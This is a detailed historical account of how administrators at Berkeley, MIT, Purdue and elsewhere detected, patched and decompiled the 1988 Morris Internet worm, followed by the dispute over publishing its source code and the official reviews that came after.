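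Also at about 6 pm, Ron Hoffmann of MIT's network group saw the worm attacking from a machine whose mail program had the debugging feature turned off. He noticed that it was running under a user name that only the finger service used. His group telephoned Berkeley, which confirmed that the worm was getting in through fingerd. Bill Sommerfeld then reproduced the attack with a harmless test program, and MIT passed on the details by telephone at about 7 pm. According to Spafford, neither group mailed or posted anything about the call, so it helped nobody else. Sommerfeld sent out a written description at 12:50 am on Friday.

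Other sites got a detailed explanation from the University of Rochester, which had played no part in these exchanges. Liudvikas Bukys posted one to Usenet at 7:21 pm, more than 11 hours after Wang wrote his. Bukys's colleague Tim Becker mailed out another 16 minutes later.

A test at Livermore showed at about 6:30 am that the first fix was not enough, but the mailing lists got no warning until 2:50 pm, when Spafford sent one after Purdue found reinfected machines of its own. He later wrote that people at several sites, including Berkeley and MIT, had known about the problem for over 12 hours without publicising it. Bostic sent out a patch for fingerd on Thursday evening, but the network corrupted it on the way, and many sites had to wait until Friday for a usable copy.

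### The phage list

Spafford's 30 administrators wrote to one another throughout Thursday about how the worm behaved and what worked against it. At 9:20 pm he turned this correspondence into a mailing list at Purdue, called phage. It began with everyone he had written to since the morning and eventually had over 300 recipients. Eichin and Rochlis thought the list was invaluable because it included many of the "right" people and messages got through almost immediately despite the network outages.

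Eichin and Rochlis date the creation of the phage list to 9:20 pm. By Spafford's own chronology, he posted to it at that same time, describing a simple method Purdue had just tested for blocking the worm. Wang's and Sudduth's messages had each depended on one recipient or one relay, but a finding sent to phage went to dozens of experts, any of whom could test it or pass it on.

But the list started late, almost 19 hours after Yee's alert, when Berkeley was about to publish its fingerd patch and much of the work of finding the worm's routes was done. Spafford could put the list together quickly only because he had spent the day writing to the people on it.

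### Telephone and Usenet

Telephone calls did not depend on the network, and a caller could ask questions. At around 8 am, two graduate students in MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science tried several times to call Yee and eventually reached Lapsley, who told them what Berkeley knew. In mid-afternoon another MIT group called Milo Medin at NASA. He passed on much of the content of messages that many of them had not yet seen, and referred them to Yee and the others at Berkeley. He also told them that the mailbridges had been closed, which had happened more than three hours earlier. The Ballistic Research Laboratory kept six telephones, each with four lines, in use throughout its response, and called the Defense Communications Agency about every three hours.

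An expert on the telephone could talk to only one caller at a time. Seeley writes that Bostic spent much of Thursday on the phone, answering panicked administrators from around the country. Meanwhile, Wang's explanation of the fingerd attack sat unread in the mail of Bostic's group.

Usenet could reach many people at once without using the mail system. Each site kept its own copy of the discussion groups and passed new articles to its neighbours, so people could read an article without connecting to its author's machine. Berkeley already had a group there for announcing fixes, where managers of Berkeley UNIX machines would naturally look. In his paper for the National Computer Security Center's post-mortem meeting, Eichin wrote that many sites had reacted to the worm by cutting off mail. The worm could still spread by its other routes, but news of the fixes could no longer arrive by mail.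 He called Usenet "an effective side-channel" for that news, although some sites had turned it off too. It was also of little use to administrators whose machines were too overloaded to display it.

Livermore gave employees a memo as they arrived at its three gates on Thursday, and later explained the fixes to a meeting of 300 people. No such method existed for the Internet as a whole. Participants at the post-mortem meeting noted that if the network had gone down completely, there would have been no way to coordinate the work or distribute patches, and they asked for an emergency broadcast system that used telephone lines.

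### Whom to believe

Participants at the post-mortem meeting concluded that administrators deciding whether to install a patch had no way to confirm who had written it or whether it was malicious. Sudduth had shown how easy it was to invent a sender. Anyone who knew how to do the same could have put Bostic's name on a patch that opened a new hole and sent it to thousands of people who were waiting for a message from Bostic.

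Programmers had some protection, because they could read what they were installing. Bostic's change to sendmail's source code disabled a single line, and someone who knew the language could see that it was harmless. Sites without the source code had to follow his instructions for altering the compiled program and trust him about what the alteration did.

Los Alamos National Laboratory had no UNIX expert on site. Its staff received conflicting advice and could not tell which fixes would work, which were reliable or who had written them. They told the post-mortem meeting that most of the information they received was inaccurate. Much of it had passed from one non-technical person to another before it reached the technical staff, who had trouble interpreting it.

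Experts had the same problem with strangers. When the MIT team called Berkeley at 5:45 am on Friday to exchange their analyses of the worm, someone else answered Bostic's phone. Eichin and Rochlis recall having some difficulty convincing him that they "weren't the bad guy". They offered an MIT number that he could look up in the Internet's official directory before calling back. This was a sound check, since an impostor would have had to answer MIT's phone. He never used it, but the two groups exchanged their code anyway.

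People mostly relied on knowing each other. Bostic addressed his note to Adams and Spafford as "Guys" and did not need to explain who he was. When Spafford forwarded the fix, he was in effect vouching for it to people who knew him, and Ts'o did the same for his colleagues at Project Athena. Nobody in this chain had the authority to order an installation, but each recipient had a reason to trust the person who had written to him. About 40 important administrators were in Berkeley for the workshop, and some of them helped to analyse the worm. The National Computer Security Center acknowledged that this "old boy network", and not government staff, had analysed and eradicated the worm.

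The arrangement worked much less well for people who knew no one in it. Even at its largest, the phage list had fewer recipients than the Internet had networks, so many sites must have depended on someone forwarding its messages. Attendees at the post-mortem meeting also heard that many system operators could not tell that the worm had attacked them, and experts were unlikely to be corresponding with such people.

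Livermore and Los Alamos were weapons laboratories of the Department of Energy. Livermore learned about the worm directly from Berkeley and told the department's headquarters at 5:30 am. Headquarters told Los Alamos at 9 am. Los Alamos first received a patch on Thursday evening, several hours after Livermore had repaired its computers and restarted its internal networks.

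## Thursday to Friday: the fixes, and why the first one was not enough

By late Thursday night, an administrator who had received every message had five ways to keep the worm off a machine. Some closed a route the worm used to get in, while others took away something it needed whichever route it used. None of them removed a copy that was already running, so the administrator still had to kill it. All times in the table are Eastern.

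| Measure | Published | What it blocked | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off network services | Thursday 2:28 am | Sendmail, fingerd and logins between trusted machines | Guessed passwords |
| Disabling sendmail's debugging command | Thursday 5:54 am | Sendmail | Fingerd, guessed passwords, trusted machines |
| Renaming the compiler and linker | Thursday 5:54 am | Every route | None |
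| Creating a directory named "sh" | Thursday 9:20 pm | Every route | None |
| Replacing fingerd | Thursday 10:18 pm | Fingerd | Guessed passwords, trusted machines, and sendmail if unrepaired |

### Switching off services

By 11:40 pm on Wednesday, staff at Berkeley had worked out that the worm came in through sendmail and rsh, the service that let users of trusted machines run commands without a password. According to Seeley, they also noticed something odd about finger and the remote-login service telnet, and began switching these services off. They did not yet know what the worm was doing with finger, which Edward Wang explained more than eight hours later, but the worm could not attack a program that was not running.

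Peter Yee's alert passed this advice to other sites. As Seeley points out, Yee did not mention rexec, a service that ran commands for anyone who supplied an account name and its password. The worm tried rexec first whenever it had guessed a password, so a site could follow Yee's advice fully and still be infected. Andy Sudduth's delayed warning did mention rexec. Together, the two messages covered every service the worm used to break in.

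Yee's list also included telnet, which the worm used only to test its targets, so switching telnet off may have prevented some attacks on a machine.

Switching off every service that accepted network connections stopped incoming mail and remote logins. Unlike unplugging the machine from the network, this let its own users still connect to other sites, but few sites could have worked this way for long.

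### The sendmail patch and its mistake

A repaired sendmail would let sites turn their mail back on. In *V1.67 (Virus posting)*, Bostic (1988) told administrators to disable sendmail's debugging command, rename the compiler and linker, and kill any suspicious processes. He named sendmail, rsh and cracked passwords as the worm's apparent routes and did not mention fingerd.

Sites with sendmail's source code had to remove one line from its list of accepted commands, then rebuild and restart the program. Sites with only the finished program had to edit the program file directly. Bostic explained how to find the word "debug" in that file (it began at position 96,972 on his machine) and overwrite the start of the word with zeros.

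Bostic called the procedure "mildly tricky". The tool for finding the word gave positions in decimal on some machines and in octal, which counts in eights, on others. An administrator who confused the two could overwrite the wrong part of the program. Bostic's test to tell which one a machine used relied on eight invisible characters in his message, which he asked readers to preserve. In his third posting he told readers to insert the eight characters by hand, perhaps because the originals had been lost in transmission.

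Using zeros was a mistake. In the language sendmail was written in, a zero marks the end of a word, so the patch turned "debug" into a command with no letters. Sending the program an empty line would then switch debugging on. The patch still stopped the worm, which sent the full word, but it left an opening for an intruder who knew about the error. Bostic's message included a record of him making the change at 5:08 am, in a session that lasted 77 seconds and did not include a test of the altered program.

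He corrected the mistake at 11:12 am, just over five hours after the first posting. In his second message, which LeFebvre reprinted, he replaced the zeros with a value that does not occur in ordinary text. He also reassured administrators that if their copy of sendmail did not contain the word "debug", they had nothing to repair.

That patch lasted until the evening. Bostic (1988), in *V1.69 (Virus posting #3)*, conceded that the previous version "only prevented the current attacker". His new instructions overwrote "debug" with "showq", the name of the command just before it in the list. Sendmail stopped at the first match, so it would never reach the second "showq", which ran the debugging command. The earlier mistake affected only sites without the source code, which were the least able to spot it. Sites with the source code had removed the command altogether.

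Even a perfect sendmail patch would have done little for a VAX with the faulty fingerd, because the worm would normally get in before it tried sendmail. Seeley, who worked from the worm's code, found that it usually attacked a new target through rsh first, then fingerd, then sendmail. The patch was more useful on Suns, where the fingerd attack failed. Berkeley probably fixed sendmail first because that attack was the easiest to see, since anyone could read most of it in the mail program's log.

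Purdue learned this when the worm reinfected its patched machines, which prompted Spafford's warning at 2:50 pm. According to Eichin and Rochlis, he told readers that the worm used rsh and the lists of trusted machines. That was correct but incomplete, since Purdue did not work out the fingerd attack for another three hours. The reinfected machines cannot have had all of Bostic's changes, because the worm needed a compiler and linker under their usual names to build itself.

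### Taking away what the worm needed

Bostic's one-sentence advice to rename the compiler and linker was more useful than the sendmail patch. The worm looked for the compiler under its usual name, "cc", in three standard directories. If it found no compiler by that name, the first stage never started, and the attacking copy gave up after waiting up to two minutes for that stage to connect back. Eichin and Rochlis call the suggestion "very wise" because it also protected machines against attacks other than sendmail, "whatever those might have turned out to be".

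To give this advice, Berkeley had to know what the worm did inside a machine, but not every way it could get in. The worm's temporary files and the compilers it started showed what it was doing. The advice therefore went out more than two hours before Wang explained the fingerd attack, and over 16 hours before Berkeley published a repair for it.

Renaming the compiler inconvenienced people at research sites, who used it for their own work. Administrators also needed it to rebuild sendmail, so Bostic told them to rename it only after they had done that. By Friday he was recommending that they rename just the linker. This was enough, because the compiler called the linker to finish a program.

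Purdue found a way to block the worm without changing either tool. Its administrators met at 4 pm on Thursday, two hours before their colleagues worked out how the worm used fingerd. They got the idea from captured copies of the worm: create a directory named "sh" in /usr/tmp, the temporary directory where the worm assembled itself. Spafford prints the commands the worm sent to a new victim, which show why this worked.

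After the main program arrived, the worm deleted any file called "sh" so that it could use the name itself. It then checked for an ordinary file of that name and, if one was still there, used a random name instead, so making a file that the worm could not delete would not have worked. Making a directory called "sh" worked because the delete command did not remove directories and the check looked only for ordinary files. The worm therefore went ahead with the name "sh", and the linker failed because it could not write a program over a directory.

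The administrators tested the method repeatedly before Spafford posted it to the phage list at 9:20 pm. It took one command and no source code. The first stage of the worm could still run and waste a little computing time, but the main program never started.

Morris could easily have designed the worm to avoid either method. A version that arrived as a finished program would not have needed a compiler or linker, and one that always used random names would have been unaffected by the directory. But he had no way to change the copies already on the network, so both methods kept working.

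They also covered the two routes that no patch could close. On Friday, Bostic wrote in *V1.70 (Virus (really worm) posting #4)* (1988) that there was not much a site could do about guessed passwords "but educate your users". He advised leaving the linker renamed for the next few days to stop the worm from moving around local networks. Guessing was a danger even at sites that had repaired both programs. Seeley cites an earlier survey of over 100 password files in which trying the account name and a couple of variations revealed between 8% and 30% of the passwords.

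### Finding the copies already inside

Blocking new infections did little for a machine that already had the worm. Bostic told administrators to look for processes named "(sh)" or with an "x" followed by random digits, and for leftover files with similar names. The worm deleted those files quickly, so they were an unreliable sign of infection. Later on Thursday, John Kohl of Digital Equipment and MIT's Project Athena was among those who suggested printing the raw contents of the temporary directory, which still held the names of recently deleted files.

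The worm cleaned up less well on overloaded machines. If it took more than 30 seconds to build itself, a programming error made it leave its files behind. Seeley reports that one machine at Utah collected 86 sets of these files in five and a half hours.

Administrators also had to decide whether to trust the other files on an infected computer. At MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, Tim Shepard reloaded part of one machine from tape to get software he knew was clean, then used it to check when files had last changed. By 1 pm on Thursday, he and Jim Fulton had established that the worm had altered nothing on that machine. According to Seeley, managers at another institution were so frightened that they erased every disk that had been online and limited what staff could restore.

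### One flaw, discovered four times

Because fingerd was a very short program, people were less likely to suspect it. At about 6 pm on Thursday, the MIT group realised that the worm was using the finger service, but could not see how. Fingerd started only one other program, under a fixed name, and both programs matched clean copies on a write-protected disk. The group telephoned Berkeley and learned that the worm attacked fingerd by "shoving some garbage at it".

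Bill Sommerfeld guessed how this worked and found the cause in the source code. The fingerd program read its input with gets, a standard routine that never checks whether the input fits in the space set aside for it. Sommerfeld's test program exploited the flaw to send back the word "Bozo!".

Wang had explained the same attack ten hours earlier, in the message that nobody had read. Including those at Purdue and Rochester, four groups solved the same problem in a little over 11 hours, three of them within about 80 minutes of one another.

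Some of this repeated work was useful. MIT gave Berkeley a working example, and Rochester's explanation reached the public. The bigger loss was the delay in repairing fingerd. Berkeley published its fingerd patch 14 hours after Wang wrote his message. If someone in the group had read Wang's message within three hours, the patch could perhaps have gone out with Bostic's correction to the sendmail patch, 11 hours earlier than it did.

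Berkeley's repair was simply to replace gets with fgets, a routine that takes the size of the available space and stops reading when the space is full. The worm's over-long query could no longer overwrite anything. Bostic published the source code of the whole program, so a site with a compiler could install the repaired version even if it had no other Berkeley source code.

Some programmers went further and replaced gets throughout their system software. By 9 November a research group at AT&T Bell Labs had removed it from its library of standard routines, one of its members told Seeley. These changes blocked attacks that nobody had yet tried. Spafford reports that people soon found at least two more long-standing flaws of the same kind in Berkeley's commands.

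### When the patches arrived

The recorded times for the fingerd patch differ by three hours. Spafford gives 7:19 pm, while Eichin and Rochlis give 10:18 pm, which matches Seeley's time once converted from Pacific. The later time must be right, because the message with the patch shows Bostic working on the sendmail patch at 6:45 pm Pacific, or 9:45 pm Eastern. Spafford probably mistook a Pacific time for an Eastern one. So Purdue's directory method came out about an hour before the fingerd patch, not two hours after it.

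Bostic's third posting reached Northwestern University at 12:13 pm on Friday, nearly 14 hours after he sent it. The code arrived damaged at other sites, so he had to send it again.

Spafford records a new copy of the fingerd patch at 2:20 pm on Friday and a final set of patches at 5:20 pm. Eichin and Rochlis mention only one posting that afternoon, at 5:04 pm. The archived text of Bostic's fourth posting contains both the fingerd code and the final advice, so Spafford's two entries, exactly three hours apart, are probably the same message, with one time not converted from Pacific time. If so, sites with a damaged copy of the fingerd patch had to wait almost 19 hours for a good one from Berkeley. By then programmers at MIT and Berkeley had disassembled the worm, and Bostic included three joke corrections to the worm's code for anyone "wishing to continue to run the worm".

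### Why one group could repair so many machines

Berkeley's patches were useful far beyond Berkeley because many manufacturers had built their systems on the same code. Kang, who worked for the computer maker Pyramid, confirmed on 11 November that the sendmail flaw was in every standard release of Pyramid's system. Kang (1988), in *Pyramid's sendmail*, told customers who were in a hurry that Berkeley's patch would work if they changed one command in the instructions. A user of another make of computer, Celerity, got the sendmail patch to work "after a bit of fussing".

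Spafford argued that the Internet and UNIX had helped to defeat the worm as well as to spread it. People could copy programs from machine to machine, and many had the source code and knew how to use it. He therefore opposed making systems deliberately incompatible as a defence, because fewer people could then help during an attack. His argument fits the events of Thursday, when programmers at four universities could each find the fault in fingerd. But because the code was shared, a flaw in Berkeley's software also exposed Pyramid's customers.

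The arrangement worked less well for sites without source code. They could alter sendmail by hand, but when a user wanted to patch fingerd the same way, Wagner (1988), in *The Internet Virus*, told him he would have to replace the whole program. In another message in the *Pyramid's sendmail* discussion, a customer reported that Berkeley's sendmail patch did not work on his machine and that the company had promised him a tape in a couple of days. He opened the program in a text editor and changed the word "debug" himself.

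GAO reported that Sun published a fix within five days. But Smith (1988), in *Internet Virus*, found problems in patching instructions posted by a Sun employee. Administrators who followed them would save a copy of the old sendmail that kept the debugging command and its full privileges. That copy did not answer network connections, but Smith advised restricting access to it anyway. He also pointed out that administrators would have to stop sendmail and change the permissions on its file before they could edit it.

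The workstation maker Silicon Graphics sent out a complete new sendmail in five parts through a Usenet group. A user at Stony Brook objected that any site passing the parts along could plant something malicious in them. Millman (1988), in *virus, fix for 3000 part 05 of 05 (last)*, admitted that nothing prevented this, but argued that an attacker would have to know exactly when the message was coming and how many parts it would have. Bates (1988), writing under the same title from a NASA research centre on 15 November, had only recently got back on the network and had received only the last part. He also objected to the repair itself, because he knew people who had needed the debugging mode to get their mail working. He thought the proper solution was to stop incoming mail from switching it on.

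More than a month after the worm, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches for sendmail and fingerd. GAO found that vendors often waited to make repairs until the next version of their software, which could take six to nine months. Testing many versions and tracing customers was difficult, and one large vendor said that sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars.

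The vendors had good reason to test their patches carefully. Bostic's first instructions had opened a new hole, and according to Seeley, the sendmail flaw arose by accident while earlier security bugs were being fixed. But Berkeley corrected its mistake the same morning, while customers without source code might wait weeks for a vendor's first patch.

Intruders took advantage of this kind of delay in November and December. Berkeley had distributed a patch for a flaw in a file-transfer program in October, but other vendors had not. Livermore had repaired its Berkeley machines and was still waiting for another vendor's patch when the intruders got in. The Mitre Corporation had installed the Berkeley patch on many of its computers, but not on the one the intruders entered. GAO described publishing a patch as starting a race, because intruders learned about the flaw at the same time as managers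 learned how to close it.

The worm lasted for about a month. Network monitoring equipment kept recording infection attempts, apparently from copies still running on the Internet, and a staff member at the National Computer Security Center told Spafford that the last attempt came in early December. Restarting a computer removed the worm from memory, so the remaining copies must have been on machines that nobody had restarted since the attack or that had been infected again.

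## Friday to 11 November: taking the worm apart, and the dispute over publishing it

The fixes could keep the worm out, but administrators still didn't know what it had already done to their machines. It might have damaged files or left something behind to run weeks later. There might also be another way in that nobody had noticed. On Thursday afternoon Milo Medin of NASA told the MIT group that the worm seemed to attack network services at random, and for a while the group feared that it was exploiting an unknown flaw common to all those services.

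To answer these questions, programmers had to study the worm. Some decompiled it, turning its machine code back into readable source code. Others ran it on test machines and watched what it did.

### Reading the code

The MIT group first needed a copy of the worm, which deleted its own files and switched off core dumps, the copies of a program's memory that UNIX saves after a crash. But at 1:30 pm on Thursday two Project Athena managers went back to the Statistics Center and collected the Sun and VAX versions from infected machines. Stan Zanarotti and Ted Ts'o also captured the VAX version, including its memory, while it was running at the Laboratory for Computer Science.

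Morris had disguised the text inside the worm, such as the names of the files it opened, by flipping the same two bits in every character. Anyone who noticed the pattern could flip them back, and by 9 pm Ts'o had written a program to do it. Morris had also removed most of the names of the worm's routines, the parts of a program that each do one job. A few remained, including "cracksome" for the routine that organised the password guessing.

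Serious decompiling at MIT began after midnight. Mark Eichin took the lead because he had recently done similar work and was the most rested, having slept until late afternoon. He divided the worm into routines and gave each to a colleague, who worked out what the machine instructions did and wrote equivalent source code. By 2:04 am Zanarotti had a version of the main routine that compiled.

The Berkeley group had started a few hours earlier, after the programmer Dave Pare arrived at 7:26 pm with special tools for the job. About half a dozen people worked there through the night. MIT telephoned at 2:20 am to arrange a code swap, but Keith Bostic could not get his colleagues to stop and collect their work, so the groups exchanged nothing until 5:45 am.

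The National Computer Security Center's chronology lists MIT as finishing at 5 am on Friday and Berkeley at 9 am, but Berkeley still had work to do. Seeley describes the Berkeley code at 9 am as "largely decompiled", and Pare wrote to the RISKS Digest (1988) that evening that most of it was complete. Berkeley was still using three terminals for the work on Monday, and did not have a complete, commented source, over 3,200 lines long, until the early hours of 11 November.

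The analysts also made mistakes. At 3:17 am two of the MIT group decided that the worm's password-encryption routine was the same as the standard UNIX one, and could not see why Morris had included it. It was a much faster version. Seeley timed both on a VAX at Utah, where encrypting 271 passwords took 54 seconds with the standard routine and less than 6 with the worm's. Eichin and Rochlis later conceded the mistake in a footnote.

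One error lasted longer, appearing in the draft paper that Eichin took to the post-mortem meeting on 8 November. He wrote that a new copy of the worm checked for an existing copy only one time in fifteen, but the code made the check six times in seven. Eichin had apparently confused the check with another routine, which did run one time in fifteen. For *The Internet Worm Program*, Spafford worked from two independent decompilations, which gave him a way to catch such mistakes.

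### Watching it run

By 1 am on Friday the MIT group had also set up a network they called the "virus net". It had a workstation for the worm to infect, a second workstation that recorded network traffic to disk, and a personal computer that monitored the traffic. They planned to put the names of other machines in many places on the first workstation to find out where the worm looked for its next targets.

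At first the MIT group could not infect the target. The worm quit silently unless it was started with the right file names, including that of its own 99-line first stage. Seeley thought that Morris might have done this to slow down people experimenting with the worm. The group had to decompile enough of the program to learn what it needed, and John Kohl got it running at 3:40 am. It soon tried to open telnet, mail and finger connections to every gateway that the target had a record of, and later tried to run commands on one of them.

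The virus net was connected to the campus network through a bridge, which the group installed mainly to keep unrelated traffic out of their recordings. MIT's workstations depended on file servers and other services elsewhere on the network, and building a system that could work alone would have taken time. Eichin and Rochlis write that they could have built a fully separate system if they had thought the risk of infecting other machines too great. Their decision was defensible because the worm had already spread to thousands of computers, but they also admit that watching it try to reach other machines was frightening and felt "beyond our control".

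The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory tried to study the worm by setting a trap for it on MILNET, fitted with special logging. Even with help from Berkeley, the laboratory's staff could not get the trap infected until early Saturday. Such a trap works best early in an outbreak, and by then MIT had had the worm's decompiled source for more than 19 hours.

Running the worm also had a more basic limitation, because people who watched it for a few hours could see only what it did in those hours, on that machine. If Morris had included an instruction to erase files in December, only somebody reading the code would have found it.

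### What the analysis settled

The most important finding was that the worm did not destroy data or try to, and left no "time bombs" to go off later. It also made no special effort to gain the privileges of a system administrator, which it would have needed to do the worst kinds of damage. Tim Shepard's check of file dates on Thursday had shown only that one machine was unharmed so far. The decompiled code showed that the worm would not destroy data on any machine, then or later, and by noon on Friday MIT could tell a press conference that no data had been at risk from the worm.

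The code also ended the fear of an unknown flaw in every network service. The worm used only the four routes already described, so an administrator who had closed them could stop looking for a fifth. Pare reported that most guesses about how the worm worked and spread were right.

Another worry was ernie, the Berkeley computer the worm was meant to contact. Zanarotti and Ts'o found its network address inside the worm on Thursday evening. When their colleagues telephoned Berkeley, nobody there could explain it. If copies of the worm were reporting to ernie, somebody might have been collecting a list of infected machines. Around midnight the MIT group thought they saw messages going to ernie and replies coming back.

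Shepard could check, because that morning he had recorded hundreds of megabytes of message headers on an infected part of the Laboratory for Computer Science's network. The machine holding them was still disconnected, so he had to go there in person. Within an hour or two he called to say that there was no unusual traffic to ernie. Seeley explains that the cause was a programming error. The routine opened one type of connection and then tried to send a different type of message through it.

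People repeated the mistaken version for days. Eichin still described the message as sent in his draft of 8 November. On the same day, John Markoff reported in a New York Times article, reprinted in the RISKS Digest, that each copy frequently signalled its location to Berkeley. A friend of Morris told Markoff that the purpose was to make researchers think the worm had come from Berkeley. That may well have been Morris's intention, but no signal ever arrived.

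### How much had to be known first

The main fixes all came before the full analysis. At 5:54 am on Thursday, when Bostic advised administrators to rename the compiler and linker, neither Berkeley nor MIT had started decompiling the worm. MIT finished decompiling it 23 hours later. Purdue had published its directory method more than seven hours before that, and Berkeley had published its fingerd patch nearly seven hours before.

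To stop the worm, people only had to know one thing it needed, such as the compiler. They did not have to know who wrote it, what it was for, or why it contained ernie's address. On Friday morning, when the decompiling was supposedly done, the analysts still could not explain why the worm had spread so fast.

But if Morris had been able to send out a new version, a fix based on one observed weakness might have worked only until he noticed it.

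Knowing more about the code did not always lead to a better defence. The people decompiling the worm found a variable called "pleasequit", which a copy set when it lost a random draw against another copy and was due to stop. Somebody suggested defining the variable in each computer's software libraries, so that every new copy would start with it already set. This was easy to do but almost useless, because by Seeley's calculation a copy that was due to quit still ran for over 15 minutes.

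The analysis was more useful against weak passwords, the route no patch could close. After programmers extracted the worm's list of 432 words, someone posted a tool that repeated its guessing attack, which administrators could use to find the accounts at risk. Livermore made all its users change their passwords and altered the password-changing program to test each new password against lists that included the worm's.

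### Whether to publish the source

By Saturday 5 November several people had privately asked the MIT group for its decompiled source, and subscribers to the phage list were arguing heatedly over whether anyone should release it. The group quickly agreed to keep the code private, as most of the other teams had, but to publish a full description of the methods the worm used at each step, so that people would understand the threat. Eichin and Rochlis accepted that someone could write a new worm from such a description, but doing so would take far more skill than adding a destructive line or two to finished source code and recompiling it.

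Ts'o set out the argument in more detail in the RISKS Digest (1988) ten days later. He warned that someone who found a new security hole could add it to the existing worm, or could add an instruction to destroy files after 12 hours. Even without the sendmail and fingerd attacks, the program might still spread by guessing passwords. He also wondered whether a person who released the code would be legally liable for what others did with it. Ts'o wanted to stop what he called the "Freshman Twit", a newcomer who knew how to type a command that deletes files and run a compiler, but not much else. He did not expect to stop a determined programmer.

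Seeley thought secrecy was mostly futile, since the worm had "published itself" by sending copies to hundreds or thousands of machines. Much of the sendmail attack was visible in those machines' logs, and decompiling the whole program had taken only a week. He thought it was more important for people to understand what had happened than to try to hide it "from everyone but the bad guys". Still, he published a description with short extracts rather than the source. His objection does not really answer Ts'o's argument, because a beginner could not have repeated that week's work.

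The two sides differed more seriously over whether honest people needed the code. Ts'o thought a description of the algorithms would serve every legitimate purpose better. But many administrators wanted to confirm for themselves that the worm had done no damage and that they had closed every security hole. Spafford called this "a valid viewpoint" in the Los Angeles Times' *Purdue Agrees to Withhold Details of ‘Virus’ Program*. With only a description, administrators had to trust the people who wrote it. The errors in Eichin's draft suggest their caution was reasonable, though few of them would have had time to check 3,200 lines of code.

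Jerry Saltzer, an MIT professor and Project Athena's technical director, argued forcefully for releasing the code at some later date. The group replied that it might do so once sites had had time to install repairs from their vendors. That could have meant a long wait, as several vendors had still not supplied repairs a month after the attack. The group was not entirely consistent, because on Friday afternoon it had "instantly agreed with glee" to Bostic's plan to publish his joke corrections to the worm, which would have helped anyone who had the source.

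### The Purdue file

On the evening of Wednesday 9 November, Rich Kulawiec of Purdue told the phage list that he was making the disassembler he and others at Purdue had used on the worm available for download, along with its output. A disassembler lists a program's machine instructions in readable symbols. This is an early step in decompiling, and the result is still far from source code.

The National Computer Security Center soon heard of the file and telephoned several people at Purdue, including Spafford, to have it removed. Eventually somebody called the university's president, and Purdue deleted it. Spafford told the Los Angeles Times that the Center feared, as he did, that someone with even a significant part of the source could "turn out something more dangerous". He said this file could not be used in that way, and the university had removed it only to be cooperative. By his account,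 the file also held copies of the worm and some partly decompiled code, neither of which Eichin and Rochlis mention.

Eichin and Rochlis thought the Center was "concerned about the wrong thing", since any infected site could easily produce its own disassembly. They also criticised it for pushing people around. The heavy-handedness is odd because the two sides agreed that the source code should be withheld. A colleague who had attended the post-mortem meeting, the day before Kulawiec's message, told Ts'o that the participants supported withholding it. The Center also depended on the goodwill of people like those at Purdue, as it acknowledged in its record of that meeting.

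Steven Bellovin, a researcher at AT&T, believed that the pressure went well beyond one university. In *Re: NSA attempts to restrict virus information*, Bellovin (1988) wrote that the National Security Agency, the Center's parent, routinely asked a contact at a university to remove a file and went to the university's president if the contact hesitated. As far as he could tell, the agency had no legal authority to order this. Ts'o replied that Purdue was the only case he knew of and asked to hear of any others. Bellovin's message names none, so the wider pressure remains unproven.

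The Center was also alarmed by a piece of decompiled code that appeared on the phage list at about the same time. Jean Diaz of MIT had forwarded it on Friday 4 November, before the argument over releasing the source code began, but it sat for several days in a mail queue at Hewlett-Packard. Ts'o estimated that it was 15% to 20% of the program. The list had several hundred subscribers by then, so nobody could take the code back.

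The table compares the forms in which people could have obtained the worm.

| Form | Who could get it | What it would take to make a new worm from it |
|---|---|---|
| The worm's own program files | Any infected site that captured them | Decompiling it first, a week's work for experts |
| Purdue's disassembly | Anyone, until Purdue deleted it | Nearly as much work |
| Partial source sent to the phage list | Several hundred subscribers | About as much work as writing one from scratch |
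| Complete decompiled source | The groups that made it and those they trusted | Adding a few lines and recompiling |
| Published descriptions | Anyone | Writing the program, which Ts'o thought had taken Morris at least a few weeks |

Deleting the Purdue file achieved very little, because only the complete source offered a real short cut, and the programmers who had it were already keeping it to themselves.

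Reporters heard that code from the worm was circulating and wrongly concluded that a second outbreak had brought down the network. On Thursday 10 November one of them called MIT, where Robert French of Project Athena told him there had been no such outbreak.

A month after Purdue deleted his file, Kulawiec (1988) announced in *Three papers on Internet worm available via FTP* that the detailed analyses by Spafford, Seeley and the MIT group were free to download from a Purdue computer. He asked readers to fetch them late at night or early in the morning to avoid overloading the machine.

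## November 1988 to 1989: what the reviews concluded

Three official reviews followed the worm. The National Computer Security Center held its post-mortem meeting on 8 November 1988, a team of senior Pentagon officials met on 14 November, and GAO reported to Congress in June 1989. All three credited a fairly small number of experts with stopping the worm and called for a permanent body to coordinate the next response.

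### The post-mortem meeting

The National Computer Security Center says over 75 people attended the meeting, while Spafford says about 50. The list of attendees has about 70 names, so the Center's figure is probably closer. About half of those listed worked for the Center or its parent, the National Security Agency. Most of the others came from the armed forces, the Department of Energy, the FBI and other government bodies. Only six were from Berkeley, MIT and the Center for Astrophysics at Harvard. Two of the six, Eichin and Rochlis, heard about the meeting indirectly at 2 am that day and flew out at 7.

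No vendor took part, although many sites depended on vendors for repairs. Eichin and Rochlis call the vendors' absence notable. UNIX vendors and users did meet on 2 December, according to GAO. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which set security standards for the government's unclassified computers, co-hosted that meeting.

The participants spent three-quarters of the day on what had happened at their sites and the rest on what to do next time. They agreed unanimously on 11 recommendations. The first was a coordination centre, supported jointly by NIST and the National Security Agency, where computer managers could report problems and get solutions at any hour, with staff answering by pager at night. The participants also wanted a response team whose members had agreed in advance to help. They pointed out that the skills for analysing a worm were specific to one operating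 system and often existed only at the company that made it, though none of those companies attended the meeting.

In case the network failed completely, the participants proposed a bank of telephone lines connected to digital tape recorders. The recorders would continuously play the patches, presumably encoded as sound, along with news of the network. A site that had disconnected, or whose mail was stuck at a relay, could then have dialled in for the fix.

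They asked for standard procedures for checking who had written a fix and whether it was safe, but did not work out how to do this. They also wanted a "good samaritan exclusion" from legal liability for people whose fixes caused unexpected harm. Keith Bostic's first sendmail patch, which accidentally opened a new hole, shows why a volunteer might want such protection.

The National Computer Security Center acknowledged how much it depended on people outside the government. It recommended maintaining relations with the "old boy network" of computer scientists, who were willing to help but whose trust the government would need. Yet within days the Center was pressing Purdue to delete its file on the worm, which was unlikely to earn that trust.

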